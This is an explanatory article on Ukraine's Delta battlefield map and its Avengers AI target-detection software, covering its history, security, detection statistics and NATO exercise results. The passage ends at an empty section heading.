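# Ukraine's Delta system: a shared battlefield map with AI target detection

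## What is Delta, and how did it become the Ukrainian forces' common system?

Delta is the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's software for gathering reports from drones, sensors, satellites and people, putting them on one shared map, and coordinating action on them. A soldier opens it in a web browser or an app on a phone, tablet or laptop and sees a map of the ground nearby, with symbols for trenches, anti-tank barriers, jamming stations, drones and enemy vehicles. Each symbol has a record with a picture, a classification, a place and time, and the name or handle of whoever reported the object. A soldier who doubts that a vehicle is still there can message that person and ask.

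A commander opens the same map with wider permissions and different filters. In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* (2026), James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, explains that a commander about to move troops through a sector can hide everything except, for example, enemy artillery, air defences and obstacles. Grupo de Diarios América's *Software vira ‘sistema nervoso’ da guerra de drones da ucrânia* (2026) describes an underground command post of Ukraine's 1st Separate Assault Regiment, where dozens of screens show the battlefield. The commander, call sign Pyrotechnician, recalls long radio conversations, but now he can open the map and see who is where and what they are doing.

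Both of them get what the military calls situational awareness, which means knowing where friendly and enemy forces are, what they are doing, and how recent that information is. Recency matters as much as position, because troops can end up sending a drone to an empty field if the map still shows a tank that left an hour ago. CEPA's *The Heart of War* compares Delta with the British air operations rooms of the Battle of Britain, where staff combined reports from radar, human observers and gun batteries into one picture for commanders. Those rooms served only the people in them, but Delta users near the front can both see the picture and add to it.

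The map, now called Delta Monitor, came first, and other programs were added later. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a late 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan for linking all its services' data and operations. Drone crews book their flights in a scheduling program that looks like a spreadsheet, so that they do not jam each other or compete for the same radio frequencies. Other programs identify drones as friend or foe, send secure messages, show live drone video (Vezha) and use AI to search such video for military equipment (Avengers). One login gives access to all of them. Lieutenant Colonel Yelyzaveta Boiko of the Centre of Innovations, the part of the ministry that builds and runs Delta, told NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, that her colleagues call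 it "Google for military".

Delta's designers built it for non-specialists. According to Frag Out! Magazine, mobilised civilians with an average age of about 40 make up a large part of the Ukrainian army, and many of them have little experience even with civilian digital systems. The Centre's support team helps them learn Delta and passes their complaints to the developers.

### From a volunteers' map to the defence of Kyiv

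In 2014, government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance") had started flying drones to gather intelligence and hoped to use them to make artillery more accurate. The drones found targets, but Yaroslav Honchar, one of the group's founders, recalls in the Grupo de Diarios América report that the information had to reach the guns through a series of radio calls, and that the target had gone by the time anyone could fire. The volunteers' solution was a shared digital map on which an observer could mark a target for everyone else to see.

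Delta's software is best dated to 2016. CSIS gives that year as the start, and Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces* reports that some Aerorozvidka members joined the armed forces that year, formed military unit A2724, and developed the first version there. ZN.ua's *Смертельна пастка на милю*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation that The New York Times published in August 2026, puts Delta's start in 2014, dating it from the drones and the idea.

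NATO was involved from early on, but accounts differ on how much. According to ZN.ua, the alliance financed the project. The Portuguese text from Grupo de Diarios América, which also relies on Honchar, says only that NATO collaborated, hoping to bring Ukraine closer to its doctrine of coordinating forces quickly. After 2014 the alliance ran several trust funds for Ukraine, including one for command, control and communications. That fund would have been the natural channel for such money, but it is unclear whether it paid for the map. The evidence of technical contact is stronger. Artem Martynenko, one of Delta's lead developers, has said that the team took part in NATO's hackathons and interoperability exercises from 2017.

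Honchar concedes that the Ukrainian army resisted the system for years and kept to paper maps and radios. At some point the army disbanded unit A2724, whose work passed to the Centre of Innovations when the ministry launched it in 2021. Delta had about 50 users on the eve of the full-scale invasion, according to *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* (Udinmwen, 2026). That is very few for software some five years old, and it suggests that the institution held Delta back more than the code did.

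The invasion of February 2022 changed this within weeks. As Russian columns moved on Kyiv, Honchar was working from a headquarters inside the nearly encircled city, with orders to find their weak points. He used Delta to turn a flood of information, some of it from civilians who had watched tanks drive past their homes, into a live picture of the advance. Ukrainian troops began hitting the more exposed points within days, he says, and the Russians eventually had to pull back. There is little doubt that Delta was used around Kyiv, but Honchar's account of its success calls for caution because he is describing his own invention. The Russian columns also had serious supply problems, and nobody has separated the map's contribution from the other causes of their retreat.

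Shephard Media's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information* reports that Aerorozvidka set up a network of situational centres after the invasion. By late 2024, CSIS found such centres in eight cities along the front, combining intelligence from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units. The same year as the invasion, the developers also connected Delta to two chatbots, eVorog and one run by the security service, which the public can still use to report Russian movements.

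In October 2022 the Centre's officers and Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, presented Delta at TIDE Sprint, a closed NATO technology event in Virginia Beach. Militarnyi's *Ukraine unveiled its own Delta situational awareness system* reported that Delta had gained more than 30 new features that year. Fedorov argued that Ukraine could test NATO's new standards in battle, which no member of the alliance could do.

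### What each "adoption" changed

News outlets announced the adoption of Delta in 2023, in 2024 and again in 2025, and each time they were right about something.

In early February 2023, the government approved Delta's deployment in the armed forces. The same decision let the developers host its cloud components outside Ukraine, where Russian missiles could not reach them. Units had been using the software in combat for a year by then, so the approval mostly made existing use official.

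The transfer to the ministry, also in 2023, is the least clear of the steps. CSIS writes that the Centre of Innovations took Delta over from Aerorozvidka that year. But Militarnyi had already named the Centre as the developer in October 2022, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) credits the Centre with leading the work since 2016, five years before the ministry launched it under that name. Most likely, much the same people kept working on Delta under several institutions, and only formal responsibility moved in 2023. CSIS reports that under state ownership, bureaucracy limited the hiring of software engineers and changes to regulations, but it judged that development had still become significantly faster than when the volunteers ran Delta alone.

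In August 2024, the headquarters of the Supreme Commander-in-Chief decided to extend Delta to the whole security and defence sector, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units* reported. Besides the armed forces, the sector includes the National Guard, the State Border Guard Service and the National Police. 112.ua's *The Delta System Will Be Used by the Entire Security and Defense* links the permission to use Delta officially to its passing a security audit.

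On 6 August 2025, Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal signed an order requiring units to use Delta, which they had previously only been permitted to use. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* quotes Shmyhal as saying that Delta would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces, at every level of command. Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* noted at the time that he gave no timetable and did not explain how the rollout would work. According to Kohanets, in *AI-Powered Battle Network*, Shmyhal announced on 8 October that the rollout was complete.

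Two months is quick for an army of that size, and "deployed" probably means that every level of command had access and instructions, not that everyone used the system well. The training figures support this reading. *22,000 service members have started the DELTA course in Army+*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, covers the course's first month on Army+, the app for service members. Of those who started, just over 5,200, about one in four, had finished the 50-odd lessons and passed the tests. The ministry takes this as a sign that the course is demanding, though some of the others were presumably still working through it.

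The number of users has still grown steeply. In late 2024 the developers were aiming for 100,000. By June 2026 NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) put the number at more than 200,000. In November Germany was set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta, according to Mukhina's *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (2026).

Official support for Delta did not protect everyone who kept it running. Soldiers quoted in ITC.ua's *Ukrainian Armed Forces disband IT units* say commanders broke up one specialist IT unit and shrank another, and they warn that Delta's work is at risk. One man with five years in the special operations forces received orders to become a diesel engineer. Others spent four months with their status unresolved, drawing their previous salary for the first two months and only 1,500 to 2,000 hryvnias after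 that. These soldiers have a grievance, but their accounts fit the earlier history, in which the army disbanded the unit that wrote Delta.

Kropyva, a tablet program that volunteers built and artillery units adopted early, stayed in use alongside Delta. A ministry survey cited by CSIS placed both among the three most-used combat systems in the Ukrainian military. Part of the reason is surely habit, since gunners are reluctant to give up a tool they trust in the middle of a war. The two programs also do different jobs. Kropyva helps a battery work out how to hit a given point, while Delta helps units find out what is at that point and who else knows about it. The programs exchange data, though in late 2024 they were still not fully integrated. The 2025 decree governs where units share information, so they can still use Kropyva to calculate shots.

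### Servers abroad, phones at the front

Delta stores and processes its data on cloud servers outside Ukraine. If a strike destroys a Ukrainian command post, another headquarters can still open the map from any approved device.

The arrangement makes sensitive military data accessible from a great many ordinary phones, some of them soldiers' own and some donated. The developers therefore control access by user and device rather than by location. Permissions are tiered, so a company commander and a general see different amounts of data. Users prove who they are with a hardware security key, a second factor on a phone, or another approved method, and administrators can revoke accounts. Major Serhii Halchynskyi, one of the developers, told the NATO audience in 2022 that Delta already followed the "zero trust" principle, under which a system verifies every user and device, even those already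 inside a military network.

A ministry-run app store adds a further layer of protection for phones by creating an encrypted compartment on the device and installing military programs inside it. If a soldier loses the phone or the enemy captures it, administrators can wipe that data remotely. In late 2024 the store offered 68 applications, 14 of them built specifically for operational needs. But CSIS noted that using the store was voluntary, so phones, where the risk was greatest, could go without this protection.

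Attackers have targeted Delta's users. In December 2022 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, described a phishing campaign that used emails and chat messages asking people to update their Delta security certificates. Some of the messages came from a compromised defence ministry email account. The linked file imitated a certificate installation while it stole documents and browser data. The attack didn't require a flaw in Delta's own servers. A few weeks earlier a pro-Russian hacking persona, Joker DPR, had claimed to have broken into the system. Such claims are hard for outsiders to assess, because an intruder with one soldier's login can produce convincing screenshots without breaching the servers. One stolen login could still do real damage. According to CSIS, Delta never deletes data, so a spy with the right permissions could use the same records that help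 analysts study how the front has moved.

Allied cyber units have scanned Delta for vulnerabilities, intrusion attempts and leaks since 2021, according to Militarnyi. In early 2026, Delta passed a two-month independent assessment against more than 160 security requirements. Such an assessment tests the system and its procedures, but a soldier could still be tricked into clicking on a fake certificate.

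The design's other drawback, probably the more serious one day to day, is its dependence on connectivity. The map is hosted on a foreign server, so it is of little use to troops who can't connect, and mobile networks near the front are poor or absent. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has eased the problem, as CSIS notes, but it also means that a large part of the Ukrainian army reaches its common map through one American company. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that the service was down along the entire front and that crews had flown combat missions without video feeds. He was talking about drone operations in general, and the extent of the disruption to Delta is not publicly known. A unit with no other connection would have been unable to receive new reports or send its own.

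Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta, but he lists compromised accounts and interrupted cloud access among the failures that units should rehearse. He proposes that devices keep a local copy of the battlefield map, good enough to fight from for a while, and synchronise again when the connection returns. The copy stops updating when the connection drops, so troops using it would need to check the time on each record as closely as the position.

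## How does drone video become a target on the map, and what does the AI do?

Many of the enemy vehicles on Delta's map first appear in a few seconds of drone video. Andreasen's article for the Modern War Institute traces one such sighting from the camera to the commander. He is arguing for a purchase, and the scene appears to be a composite of things he saw during his assignment, but it shows clearly who does what.

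### One vehicle, from camera to commander

Before take-off, a drone crew books its flight in Mission Control, the scheduling program, and enters the time, place and type of mission, such as reconnaissance, a strike or correcting artillery fire. CSIS reports that crews planned around 106,000 missions a month this way in late 2024. During the flight, the drone's video goes to Vezha, a video analysis platform that a Territorial Defence battalion first built for its own use. People watching the same stream can talk to each other and analyse the video together, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*.

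In Andreasen's example, an operator has thirty live feeds on one screen, chosen by unit and area. Some come from neighbouring crews whose cameras overlap the same sector. Nobody can watch thirty videos closely for hours, so Avengers searches them in the background. It detects a probable vehicle in another crew's feed, and an alert flashes beside that feed. An alert that no person has checked is called a cue, and no new symbol has appeared on other users' maps yet.

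A person now reviews the video and identifies the object. Reviewers should be only as specific as the evidence allows, for example calling one object a "howitzer" and another just a "car", and they can mark the object as friendly, enemy or unknown. The reviewer then publishes it to a layer, a set of records that users with permission can switch on, filter and share. Publishing creates the object record behind the new map symbol.

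Users in the area can see the new symbol in Delta Monitor immediately, and those who have set an alert for that zone or type of object also get a message. Several people can then add to the vehicle's record at once, so nobody has to retype the coordinates or wait for a screenshot. The reconnaissance crew keeps its camera on the vehicle while an analyst refines the classification, perhaps using older images from Delta Intelligence, which stores collected data and pictures. An electronic warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst would not. An intelligence cell called 2IIC, which supports Ukraine's drone forces, may correct the entry or add to its history.

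A commander decides whether to attack. Here the vehicle is inside the unit's own area, and the local commander has already delegated the authority to act. A strike crew checks whether it has the range, payload and time, and it can ask the people who filmed the vehicle whether it is still moving. Units can use another program, Target Hub, to turn an object on the map into a task, assign it and prioritise it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions* says that neighbouring units can see which targets someone is already handling, which should stop two crews from using ammunition on the same truck.

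Andreasen contrasts this with his own army, where a drone crew may report a position by voice and send a screenshot to a staff section. Soldiers there may enter the target in a command-post program, develop it in an intelligence system and type it into the artillery's software, by which time the vehicle may have driven off.

Ukrainian units have had long delays too. *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*, from Euromaidan Press, reports the corps' account that Target Hub cut a three-day wait before a strike to minutes. The corps is describing its own project, and software was probably only part of the problem. Military insiders told the outlet that lower-level officers worry about being punished for going against a superior, and a new program does not remove that fear.

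### Several observations, one record

Besides drone video, the map draws on satellites, sensors and people. In 2025, Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, said the ministry was also using AI on radar and acoustic signals, artillery information, intelligence reports and historical records, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. Officials say little in public about intercepted communications, which would most likely arrive as finished intelligence reports that omit how they were intercepted.

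Each source has a weakness. A satellite image can cover a whole district but may be hours old when an analyst opens it. Radar can give a position but not a picture. A civilian using one of the chatbots may have seen a column pass an hour ago and know only the name of the road, so the message mainly helps tell a drone crew where to look.

Data fusion means working out which of these reports are about the same thing. Suppose a drone films a howitzer beside a tree line at 10:00. At 10:20 a radar traces outgoing shells to a point 80 metres away, and at 11:00 another drone finds a howitzer under a net 300 metres further on. A commander may count three guns if each report becomes a separate symbol on the map. Once an analyst links the reports, the map shows one gun, last seen at 11:00 under the net. A strike crew can also see from the linked reports that the gun works and that its crew moves it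 after firing.

If an analyst mistakenly links reports of two different howitzers, one real gun disappears from the map, while failing to link reports of the same howitzer makes the map show guns that don't exist. Agreement between reports can also mislead, because reports from two people who watched the same video amount to only one observation. Andreasen wants units to train with duplicate reports, stale tracks and conflicting classifications, so he evidently doesn't expect the software to sort these out. In his account, crews and analysts do most of the linking, and it is unclear how much Delta automates.

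CSIS reports that in late 2024 military personnel were entering information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, many of them presumably repeat sightings. The developers were planning AI tools to read written reports and turn them into map objects. This would save typing, but each object would still have to be checked against those already on the map.

Talia Beech, a technical adviser at NATO Allied Command Transformation, built a model to estimate where endangered birds gather and how many there are, then adapted it to Russian forces. The model analyses the density and direction of movement across large areas and does not track individuals. In June 2026 NATO was still integrating it into Delta. It could help an analyst decide which district needs more drone flights, but a crew would still have to find the vehicles.

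### How Avengers learns to find a tank

Avengers mainly detects vehicles and other military equipment in video from drones and fixed cameras. Like similar detectors, it learns from examples that people have labelled. Typically, a labeller goes through video frames, draws a box around each vehicle and records what it is. A neural network predicts the boxes and labels for the same frames. The training software measures how far each prediction is from the labeller's answer and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can find tanks in new frames, as long as those frames look reasonably similar to the ones used in training.

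The labelling never finishes because a detector trained on summer footage may do badly in snow, and a tank with a home-made metal cage welded over it no longer has the outline of a tank. Myronenko said that thousands of new videos were coming in daily and that a dedicated team was labelling them continuously.

Detectors normally give each possible object a score, and the developers choose how high the score must be before the software alerts the user. Lowering this threshold helps the software find more of the real vehicles but also raises more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, because software that flagged everything would find every vehicle.

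### The ministry's figures

In September 2024 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reported that the Avengers software was detecting 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week, the first widely quoted figure. That is over 600,000 a year, far more than Russia can have at the front. The figure therefore measures how busy the software was, and must include many repeat sightings and perhaps some errors.

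The best-known figures date from 2025, when officials presented Avengers at the London Defence Conference. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* reported that the program could identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. In August 2026, the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* repeated the 70% figure and added that the system was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Myronenko had given a figure of over 50,000 a year earlier, but he was counting fixed-wing drones, so the real growth may be smaller than it looks.

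The 70% figure has stayed the same while its description has changed. In spring 2025 it was a share of vehicles and equipment, and in October Kohanets reported it as a share of "unique" equipment units. By August 2026 it was a share of "all enemy targets", in a release that lists infantry and drones among the targets in the training data. Avengers may have improved enough to find people and aircraft as reliably as it once found tanks, but it is at least as likely that the ministry reused an old number.

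If "unique" means that a vehicle counts as found once Avengers has detected it at least once, the software gets several chances at each vehicle. A hypothetical detector that recognises a given tank in only 20% of looks would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of recognising it at least once in five independent looks. Real looks at the same tank are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller, but longer footage would still raise the share of vehicles counted as found. It would also give the software more chances to mistake a shed for a truck.

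The 70% is a share of the equipment visible in the video that Avengers processed, not of all Russian equipment at the front. A tank inside a barn, or in a sector where no drone was flying, does not count as a miss.

The 2.2-second figure is also unclear. Kohanets gives it as an average, but it appears as "as little as 2.2 seconds" in the ministry's text in Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, which would make it the best case. Either way, it covers only the software's part, and a careful human check could easily take longer.

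CSIS writes that Avengers can tell decoys from real targets, and the ministry wrote for Digital State UA that it detects camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light. But in October 2025 the government was still working on night detection, and the ministry did not claim that ability until August 2026. None of these publications gives a false-alarm rate, describes the test videos, or reports results for decoys or camouflaged vehicles. The lack of decoy results is the most worrying gap, because a good dummy tank copies the shape that a detector has learned to look for.

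### Why the cues need checking

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing false-alarm rate matters. Suppose Avengers examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real military vehicles and the rest are bushes, wrecks, sheds and farm machinery. The software finds 70% of the real vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, a rate invented for this example.

| | Cue | No cue | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
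| Real military vehicle | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Something else | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| Total | about 34 | about 966 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 34 cues are right, or about 41%. The software is rarely wrong about any one object, but there are so many harmless objects that false cues outnumber correct ones. A crew that fired at every cue would waste more than half its attacks and might hit a farmer's tractor.

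The share of correct cues depends heavily on where the drone is flying. If it had found an armoured column and 200 of the 1,000 objects were real vehicles, the same software would produce 140 correct cues and 16 false ones, so about 90% would be right. Reviewers used to good cues in a busy sector may therefore trust them too much in a quiet one.

A human reviewer with enough time and a clear enough picture can remove the 20 false cues. But reviewing cues won't find the six vehicles that Avengers missed, because there was no alert for them, so drone crews still have to watch their own video.

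### AI on board the drone

News reports often confuse Avengers with drones' own AI. Some drones put boxes and probable labels on the pilot's live display, which helps one crew search the area in front of its camera. The computing happens on the aircraft or in its control station, and the drone need not connect to Delta. A cheap drone with no AI on board can still stream video to Vezha, where Avengers can search it.

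Tracking a target in the final approach is another separate function, and it needs no connection to Delta either. A person chooses the target or the exact aim point, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it through the last seconds of flight, when jamming often breaks the radio link. Soldiers call one version "pixel lock". Andreasen found that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more targets that way. A good pilot can adjust the aim point and notice when the software is tracking the wrong object. Tracking also can't correct an out-of-date coordinate.

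The systems do share training data. In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described two common uses for models trained on the Avengers images. One is the final-approach guidance just described. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry doesn't say whether a person confirms the target first. Andreasen says that systems that can search, select and attack entirely by themselves are still uncommon.

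### Avengers Labs and its foreign users

Developers train these models on Avengers Labs, a platform that the Centre of Innovations set up in early 2026. It holds about five million labelled frames, most of them from Delta. Variety matters more than the number of frames, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and at 25 frames a second five million would be only about 56 hours of film. The collection looks varied, since the frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* describes footage of people under attack, such as a soldier jumping aside or a driver swerving to avoid a drone.

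Users train, adjust and test their models inside the platform and can't download the images. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, adds that the ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, to protect troops who are still fighting. These restrictions limit what a spy in a client company could steal. They probably also make the developers' work harder, since a team whose model keeps confusing two vehicles would normally start by looking through the images.

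The ministry announced access for Ukrainian defence companies in August 2026. Applicants must not have owners or managers with Russian ties, do business in Russia, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory.

Britain became the first foreign partner the same month. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reports that 92 British defence companies applied and 12 were accepted. The British government was especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable. One of the first pilot projects, described in the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors around military bases, to guard against hostile agents and protesters.

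Denmark followed in November 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) states that the agreement allows the Danish Defence AI Centre to train its own models on the platform, and that Danish companies and research institutes may join later. The two countries want models that both their armed forces can use. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) notes that the Danish ministry's announcement did not say what military tasks the models would do or when they would be ready.

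## What have the war and NATO exercises shown about how well Delta works?

In August 2024, Ukraine's defence minister, Rustem Umerov, said that Ukrainian forces had destroyed more than $15 billion worth of Russian equipment thanks to Delta, Militarnyi reported. On 6 August 2025 his successor, Denys Shmyhal, said the forces were using the system to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, according to Rozouvan. The defence ministry's 2026 figures count drone hits, meaning recorded impacts on the intended target, whether or not they destroyed it. Averre reports about 105,800 hits in January and 257,264 in October, a rise from roughly 3,400 to 8,300 a day.

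These numbers leave little doubt that Ukrainian forces run much of their war through Delta, but they are much weaker evidence that Delta caused the destruction. Umerov gave no method for deciding which losses were "thanks to" the software. If the ministry counted every vehicle that was marked on the map before it was destroyed, the total would grow as more units used the map, even if those units would have found and hit the same vehicles by radio.

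The rise during 2026 is especially hard to attribute to Delta. The August 2025 order had already extended Delta to every level of command, so access to the software probably changed little while monthly hits more than doubled. Soldiers may have got better at using it, and the developers kept adding features. But a larger supply of drones, more experienced crews, new tactics and better flying weather in October than in January could each explain a good part of the increase. Units also earn rewards for hits they can prove on video, which gives them a reason to record hits that might once have gone uncounted.

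A fair test of Delta would compare brigades that relied on it with similar brigades that did not yet, on similar stretches of front and with the same drones. There were probably many such pairs in the years before the 2025 order. The ministry also has useful data. According to CSIS, Mission Control automatically records how drones perform, and crews often add notes on enemy jamming. But the ministry does not appear to have published such a comparison. The nearest substitutes are Honchar's story of the defence of Kyiv and the 8th Corps' claim to have cut a three-day wait to minutes, both of which come from people describing their own project.

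### Too many alerts

Soldiers rarely criticise Delta in public, and in wartime they may have good reasons not to, but outsiders have reported some weaknesses. In late 2024 CSIS found that some units had built all their communications around Delta's messaging program, while others didn't use it because of problems with its usability and its capacity to serve many users.

Andreasen is franker about Delta's troubles in an HSToday article written with Bill Edwards, a retired US colonel. *Ukraine’s DELTA System Shows How Drones, Data, and Leadership Shape Modern Security* describes small groups of junior analysts who reportedly face thousands of AI-flagged targets every day. If five analysts split 5,000 flagged targets evenly over an eight-hour shift with no breaks, each would have to judge 1,000, with just under 29 seconds for each. That is plenty of time to judge a tank in an open field but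 may be too little for a shape under trees.

Once analysts fall behind, a better detector may not help much. It finds more vehicles, which lengthens the queue of alerts, and a vehicle may have left by the time someone checks the alert. Andreasen and Edwards argue that alerts need ranking by priority, which would at least put an air-defence launcher ahead of a parked truck.

They also report that people on the Ukrainian side sometimes mistake friendly drones for hostile ones, although Delta has a program, UA DroneID, to prevent this. The article links the errors to incomplete adoption, which is plausible because the program can identify a drone as friendly only if its crew uses it.

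### Can allied systems read Delta's data?

NATO has mostly tested Delta's interoperability, meaning whether it and other countries' systems can exchange data and interpret it in the same way. This is a narrower question than how useful Delta is in combat. The main test is CWIX, an annual exercise in which engineers connect military systems and check what data each one receives. If Delta sends the record of an enemy howitzer, the allied system should show an enemy howitzer at the same place and time, not an unknown vehicle.

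Ukraine's team began in 2019 with one data standard in one of the exercise's focus areas and stayed at that level for three years, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. It tested four standards the next year and five across 13 areas in 2024. CSIS reports that in 2023 Delta proved compatible with 15 command and situational awareness systems from 10 countries, three of them developed by NATO. By 2024 it could exchange a full operational picture, including medical and logistics data as well as force positions.

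In *Ukraine's Delta battlespace management system may be used in NATO joint planning*, Boiko told Rozouvan which two formats are used to share the battlefield picture. NATO Vector Graphics sends map overlays, which consist of symbols and lines that another system can draw. The Multilateral Interoperability Programme's format uses a common data model, so the receiving system gets a description of each object that it can sort and search.

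NATO staff confirm that this is solid progress. But CWIX does not check whether a reported howitzer is really there, so a record that is two hours old or wrong can still pass through both formats without error.

The most practical result was a link to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system in the Krab howitzers and Rak self-propelled mortars that Ukraine uses. At CWIX in 2024, Delta sent TOPAZ a combined picture that included the positions of friendly forces. Gunners need those positions to avoid shelling their own side, and with a direct transfer nobody has to type them in. The Ukrainian ministry announced the integration that July. It is unclear how many batteries at the front have used the link since.

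In 2023 the developers also confirmed that Delta could exchange information over Link 16, a NATO data link that F-16 fighters and many other Western weapons use. In principle, a pilot could see a threat that a ground unit had just reported, but the aircraft and ground stations would also need suitable radios and encryption keys. We can't infer from the 2023 result how often Ukrainian pilots receive Delta's data in flight.

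CWIX has grown to more than 600 capabilities and over 30,000 tests in three weeks, according to the NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers*. Delta's results from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to be public.

### A hundred drones off Portugal

REPMUS, a naval exercise with unmanned vehicles that Portugal hosts each September, has tested whether Delta can coordinate machines as well as share a map. In 2024 the Ukrainian navy took part for the first time and used Delta to coordinate more than 50 unmanned vehicles in the air, on land, on the water and underwater. The developers also connected a four-legged robot from the German company Rheinmetall. The tasks included hunting submarines, clearing mines and protecting undersea infrastructure. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said that Delta exchanged data with other combat systems and helped tell friend from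 foe.

In the 2025 exercise, Ukraine joined the red team, which plays the enemy, and the team ran its operations through Delta. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian combat system DELTA became primary command platform for combined multinational team* reports that the software coordinated more than 100 unmanned platforms and that all the team's video went through Vezha. The whole exercise involved 24 nations and some 300 platforms, according to the European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems* (2025), so Delta handled perhaps a third of them. Shmyhal's figure of "hundreds" in the ministry's release seems high.

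The ministry adds that the team validated Delta's use of "the latest STANAG", a NATO standardisation agreement, but does not specify which one. Nobody scored the teams against each other. Captain Valter de Bulha Almeida of the Portuguese navy told reporters that he cared more about developing tactics than about who was winning (Defense News, 2025). REPMUS therefore shows that a multinational team can run a mixed fleet through Delta for several weeks, but not whether the team would have done worse with another system.

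### American armour in Bavaria

Andreasen writes for the Modern War Institute that a platoon-sized Ukrainian element "stopped an armored brigade in its tracks" during a spring 2026 exercise at the US Army's training centre in Hohenfels, Germany. A platoon normally has a few dozen soldiers and a brigade several thousand.

The exercise was evidently Combined Resolve. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*, which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal, puts the American side at around 3,500 people, mostly from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team. The Ukrainians came from the 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis. Reconnaissance drones spotted the dust that American vehicles kicked up, and attack drones followed. The "kills" came so fast that the organisers had to return destroyed vehicles to the field as new units to keep the exercise going.

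However, the drones rarely had to hit anything. According to NDTV, an observer could declare a kill when a drone flew over or close enough to a vehicle. In a real attack, a drone may lose its signal in the last seconds, miss, or hit a tank that then drives on. So the exercise was a fairly good test of finding vehicles but a poor test of destroying them.

Comparing a platoon with a brigade also leaves out the battalion that fought alongside the Ukrainians. Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the American companies, explains in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened* that the Ukrainians were reinforcing the Warrior Battalion, the training centre's permanent opposing force. His company drove in through the only gate with Ukrainian drones already overhead, and he says it lacked the counter-drone equipment he would have wanted. Meduza's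 *WSJ* (2026) reports that the Americans had standard electronic warfare and counter-drone systems. Both accounts may be true, since the standard equipment may not have been good enough.

Watson's soldiers adapted within hours. They spread out, hid their Bradley fighting vehicles under heavy trees and became more careful about when they moved. Later they drove through steep gullies instead of along the trails they knew the drones would be watching. The opposing force still found them, he says, but it needed scouts on the ground to exploit what the drones saw. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (2026) also reports that the Americans got better at camouflage, dispersal and electronic warfare during the exercise. Midway through, the Ukrainians changed sides and coached them. Watson is defending his own company, but his account illustrates that Delta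 can show only what someone has seen.

It is unclear how much of the Ukrainian success was due to Delta, which Andreasen lists alongside constant reconnaissance, specialised strike and jamming crews, direct communication between crews, and authority that commanders had already delegated. His best evidence for the software is that American crews often saw parts of the fight, but the information moved too slowly through their formation for anyone to respond. A shared map would help with that, but letting local commanders order strikes without asking headquarters may save as much time as the software does.

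Watson calls the Ukrainians' speed from sensor to weapon a masterclass but doesn't mention Delta. The Euromaidan Press summary doesn't mention it either. In that summary, a person who was present points to the experience of Ukrainian crews, who have spent years repairing and adapting drones under fire, which American operators have never had to do. Andreasen himself calls the lesson "organizational". The organisers could have learned more about Delta by running the same attack twice with the same Ukrainian crews, once with the software and once with radios and an ordinary digital map.

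### Hedgehog in Estonia

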